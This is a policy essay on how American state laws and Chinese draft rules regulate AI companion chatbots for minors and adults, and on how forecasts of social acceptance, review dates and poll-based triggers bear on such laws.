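Few laws state a forecast, but many depend on one. The table gives the position of five American measures in early December 2026.

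| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Warnings and crisis referrals | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Companion chatbots and under-18s | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | Warnings and crisis referrals | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York, Article 48 | Companion features for under-18s | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
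| Ohio, House Bill 469 | AI personhood and marriage | Not enacted; last recorded hearing 13 November 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This is a test of capability, so a general chatbot can qualify even if few people use it for company. The law also required companies to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot was not human. The reminder that the chatbot is not human is based on the assumption that people become less attached to a chatbot when they remember this. That is doubtful, since people who exchange vows with chatbots presumably know they are not human.

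Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, goes much further. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. The default settings, which only a parent can change, limit a child to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, and prevent the chatbot from carrying memories between conversations or sending push notifications. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and parents can't waive that duty.

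A change in norms would affect the two parts of Adam's Law differently. If parents come to accept AI companions, each family can lift the time limits without a new vote, but the rule against romance would stay the same whatever parents thought. Even the time limits may remain after parents stop disapproving of AI companions, because people tend to keep defaults, as the employees automatically enrolled in a pension plan did.

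New York's first law covered systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship and exempted those designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency (New York State Senate, *Section 1700*, 2025). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires companies to tell users, both adults and children, that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours.

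The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. It bans 12 kinds of feature for minors, including any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user and any use of personal information learned more than 12 hours earlier. Most British adults who seek company from AI already use general chatbots, and the wider definition makes sense if children will do the same. A company may offer the banned features only to people whose age it has checked, so adults who want an AI friend will have to pass an age check.

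A rule for children can also change the acceptance that forecasters are trying to predict. A New Yorker who is 22 in 2036 will have lived under the ban since the age of 12 or 13. The ban might make AI friendship seem strange to these new adults, or more attractive, so a projection of generational replacement that assumes they will think like today's young adults could be wrong in either direction.

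The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from being spouses or company directors and declare them nonsentient for all legal purposes. The bill has no review date, which implies either that evidence of AI sentience will never become persuasive or that the legislature should ignore such evidence until someone repeals the law. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said in an article on the Ohio House of Representatives website that the bill was more about stopping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions than about marriage. By his account, the bill is an attempt to act while it is still easy to do so. Meeker (2025), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expected no direct cost to the state.

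Ohio's *House Bill 469* (2025) has three listed committee hearings, all in the autumn of 2025. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends this month. If it passed and norms later changed, the mistake would do fairly little harm, because a later legislature could repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on human-like AI interaction in December 2025. The draft would require companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, to watch for signs of dependence, and not to make replacing human contact a design goal. It also encouraged AI companionship for older people. The regulator therefore seems to have expected AI companionship to spread, and to have wanted to influence who uses it and how.

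In October 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require age checks. The bill relies on the checks working and on children not moving to services beyond the reach of American law. A year later, Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, which left the matter to the states.

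### Governing when the forecast is poor

Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct. A review date is the simplest way to do this, but neither California law has one. The state has already changed SB 243 before seeing its results. Adam's Law, which deletes the duties toward known minors, was signed ten months before companies must send their first yearly reports on crisis referrals in July 2027. When legislators proposed an earlier change, industry groups objected that nobody had yet seen how the law worked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). The objection is reasonable, though legislators who thought children were in danger had a reason not to wait.

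The change may also leave no state rule requiring the three-hour reminder in the first half of 2027. The deletion specifies no later date, so it would presumably take effect on 1 January, as most new Californian laws do, but the new protections for children do not start until 1 July.

The reports will be hard to interpret because SB 243 requires them to include the number of crisis referrals but doesn't require the number of users. If referrals rose from 10,000 to 20,000, the cause could be twice as many users, more distress among the same users, or better detection. A count of monthly users would help separate these explanations. It would also give forecasters a record of use over time that doesn't depend on what people admit to pollsters.

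A review also has to come late enough for the polls to detect a change. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 percentage points. Acceptance would take about 14 years to rise that much at 0.3 points a year, as in the example of generational replacement, and just over three years at 1.3 points a year, the rate at which Americans changed their minds about same-sex relationships after 2002. A three-year review of attitudes could therefore miss all but a rapid shift, unless the polls were much larger. Use can change within months, as near-daily AI use did in 2026, so a yearly review of use would be worthwhile.

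Pilots such as Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions give regulators evidence before they extend a rule. California could, for example, ask companies to randomly assign some teenagers a one-hour daily limit and others a two-hour limit, and then compare the two groups' sleep and friendships. But a pilot would reveal little about norms, because people who wait for others to go first won't respond to a trial of a few thousand strangers.

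Regulators can also adjust a law without a new vote. New York's attorney general may add features that simulate companionship to the banned list, but the law doesn't let her remove features already on it. If norms became more permissive, or if research found that some kinds of AI friendship helped teenagers, the legislature would have to change the list.

Some rules are useful however norms change. Both states require companies to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) sets out. That duty makes sense whether 5 or 50 per cent of adults have an AI companion, and whether or not their neighbours approve. The clause in Ohio's bill that makes owners and users responsible for harm also makes sense however common or accepted companions become. Lawmakers should prioritise rules like these when forecasts are poor. But a crisis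 referral doesn't help someone who is content with a chatbot and slowly loses touch with her friends.

### A trigger and how it could go wrong

A trigger puts a rule into effect when a measurement reaches a set level, so legislators don't have to guess the date. China's draft, for example, required a security assessment from any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

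Suppose an American law orders a review of AI companions once 10 per cent of adults say in a yearly poll that they use AI for companionship every day. The poll is as precise as AP-NORC's, and real use stays at the level that produced AP-NORC's 6 per cent. In the second year, the pollster adds "or emotional support" to the question, and more people say yes without changing their behaviour. The table shows how likely the poll is to trigger the review, depending on the share of all adults who would say yes to the new question.

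| Share who would say yes | Chance in one poll | Chance in at least one of five polls |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (wording has no effect) | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 8% | 2% | 11% |
| 9% | 17% | 61% |
| 12% | 95% | Almost certain |

With the old wording, sampling error would almost never set off the trigger. If the new wording adds three percentage points, a false alarm within five polls is more likely than not. If rounding also lets a result of 9.5 per cent count as 10, the chance of a false alarm in a single poll rises from 17 to 32 per cent.

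Legislators could require two consecutive polls to reach 10 per cent. In the third row of the table, that would cut the chance of a false alarm over five polls from 61 per cent to about 10 per cent, but it would add a year's delay if the rise is real. It would help little in the last row, because both polls would use the same misleading question. Legislators would get better protection by writing the question, the answer options and the rounding rule into the law, and by requiring any new wording to run alongside the old one.

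The trigger can also fail to activate when it should. If 20 per cent of adults used AI for companionship every day but only 40 per cent of them admitted it, polls would show 8 per cent on average, and a single poll would reach the threshold only about 2 per cent of the time.

Company records don't depend on users' candour, but the count still depends on how companionship is defined. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) estimated that between 3.4 and 39.8 per cent of general chatbot use resembles companionship. The low figure comes from an Anthropic study and includes only conversations about feelings, companionship and roleplay. The high figure comes from an OpenAI study and includes small talk. If those shares applied to users, a chatbot with a million users would have either 34,000 or 398,000 companion users. A threshold of 100,000 would fall between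 the two, giving the company an interest in the narrower definition.

A legal trigger based on polling should start a review instead of a ban, because a small change in a question's wording can set it off by mistake. A mistaken review would lead to a few unnecessary hearings, while an automatic ban could take AI companions away from millions of people.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

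Publishing a forecast of acceptance may change acceptance. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this doesn't always make accurate public forecasts impossible, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it. Suppose 30 per cent of adults accept AI partners today, and 36 per cent would in ten years if nobody published a forecast. Each point by which a published forecast exceeds 30 persuades another 0.2 per cent of adults. If the forecast is *f*, the outcome is

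36 + 0.2 × (*f* − 30)

A forecast of 36 would be slightly too low, because it would produce an outcome of 37.2, while a forecast of 37.5 would produce exactly 37.5. In practice nobody knows how strongly people react to a forecast, which is the 0.2 in this example. If they react strongly, as they do near a tipping point, a forecast of 30 and a forecast of 60 could each come true once published, and the forecaster would in effect be choosing between the two outcomes.

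A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a panel warned that half of teenagers would have an AI partner by 2032 and a legislature responded with a ban that worked, a grader would mark the panel wrong even though its warning had been useful. Forecasters can avoid this by making the prediction conditional on no new restrictions and leaving it unscored if a legislature acts.

Companies have a reason to exploit this influence, because legislators may hesitate to restrict something they think will soon be normal. Muldoon and Mullally cite a consultancy's estimate that the market for AI companions will reach $140.754 billion by 2030. The estimate is given to the nearest million dollars, although the industry discloses very little. Qian and colleagues could find revenue data for only 4.2 per cent of the companies selling romantic or sexual companions.

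Predictions of inevitability can influence even officials with no commercial interest in AI. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, arguing that a ban could not prepare young people for "a future where AI is ubiquitous". He signed Adam's Law 11 months later. His forecast of widespread adoption did not settle whether to ban some chatbots for children, since the law could prohibit chatbots that flirt with them even if chatbots that help with homework were everywhere.

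Companies sometimes support restrictions, as OpenAI did with Adam's Law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Trade associations opposed an earlier version as too burdensome, and a group representing start-ups thought it would cost small firms disproportionately (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). A company's position may reflect the costs it can afford more than its view of what the public will accept. Legislators can ask any company that calls acceptance inevitable for a forecast with a number, a date and a resolution criterion, and for the usage data behind it.

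### Predicted and justified acceptance

An accurate forecast that most people will approve of AI partners wouldn't show that they should, just as disapproval today doesn't show that AI partners are wrong. With technology, it is easy to confuse what people approve of with what they should approve of, because a product can change the standards people use to judge it.

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices. The examples in the table apply this list to AI companionship.

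| Mechanism | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Adding options | A widower can have company in the evening without remarrying |
| Changing the costs of decisions | Leaving a bad marriage is easier for someone who won't be alone |
| Enabling new relationships | People feel that they owe loyalty to an AI partner |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | People expect a spouse to be as patient as a chatbot |
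| Changing the balance of power in relationships | A company can alter or withdraw someone's partner |
| Changing perception | People come to see constant availability as part of love |

The list gives forecasters reasons why acceptance might change in ways that today's arguments don't suggest. For instance, someone who has come to expect constant patience may no longer see a chatbot's patience as a harm to her marriage.

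Danaher and Sætra explain how moral change happens, but not whether a given change is an improvement. That depends partly on what caused it. Many Americans came to accept same-sex marriage because they knew someone who was gay, which gave them better evidence about the people they were judging. We would have a similar reason to respect growing acceptance of AI partners if it came from seeing lonely friends become happier, but much less reason if it came from companies designing companions that were painful to leave.

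This standard also casts some doubt on our own views, since every generation's morals have causes it didn't choose. But people can still ask whether they would keep an opinion after learning how they came to hold it and what harm the practice does. Pollsters could test this by telling a random half of respondents about the evidence of harm and the companies' design choices before asking everyone whether AI partners are acceptable. If approval were much lower in the informed half, the predicted majority would be weak support for a permissive law.

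Rights also limit how far forecasts of social acceptance should guide the law. A lonely man's freedom to have an AI partner would still carry some weight even if 90 per cent of adults disapproved. Nor would approval from 90 per cent give a company the right to manipulate him. A legislator who believes that romantic chatbots harm children can vote to ban them even if she expects most parents to approve of them by 2036. The forecast does give her a reason to gather evidence of the harm now, because she will need it to defend the ban to those parents.
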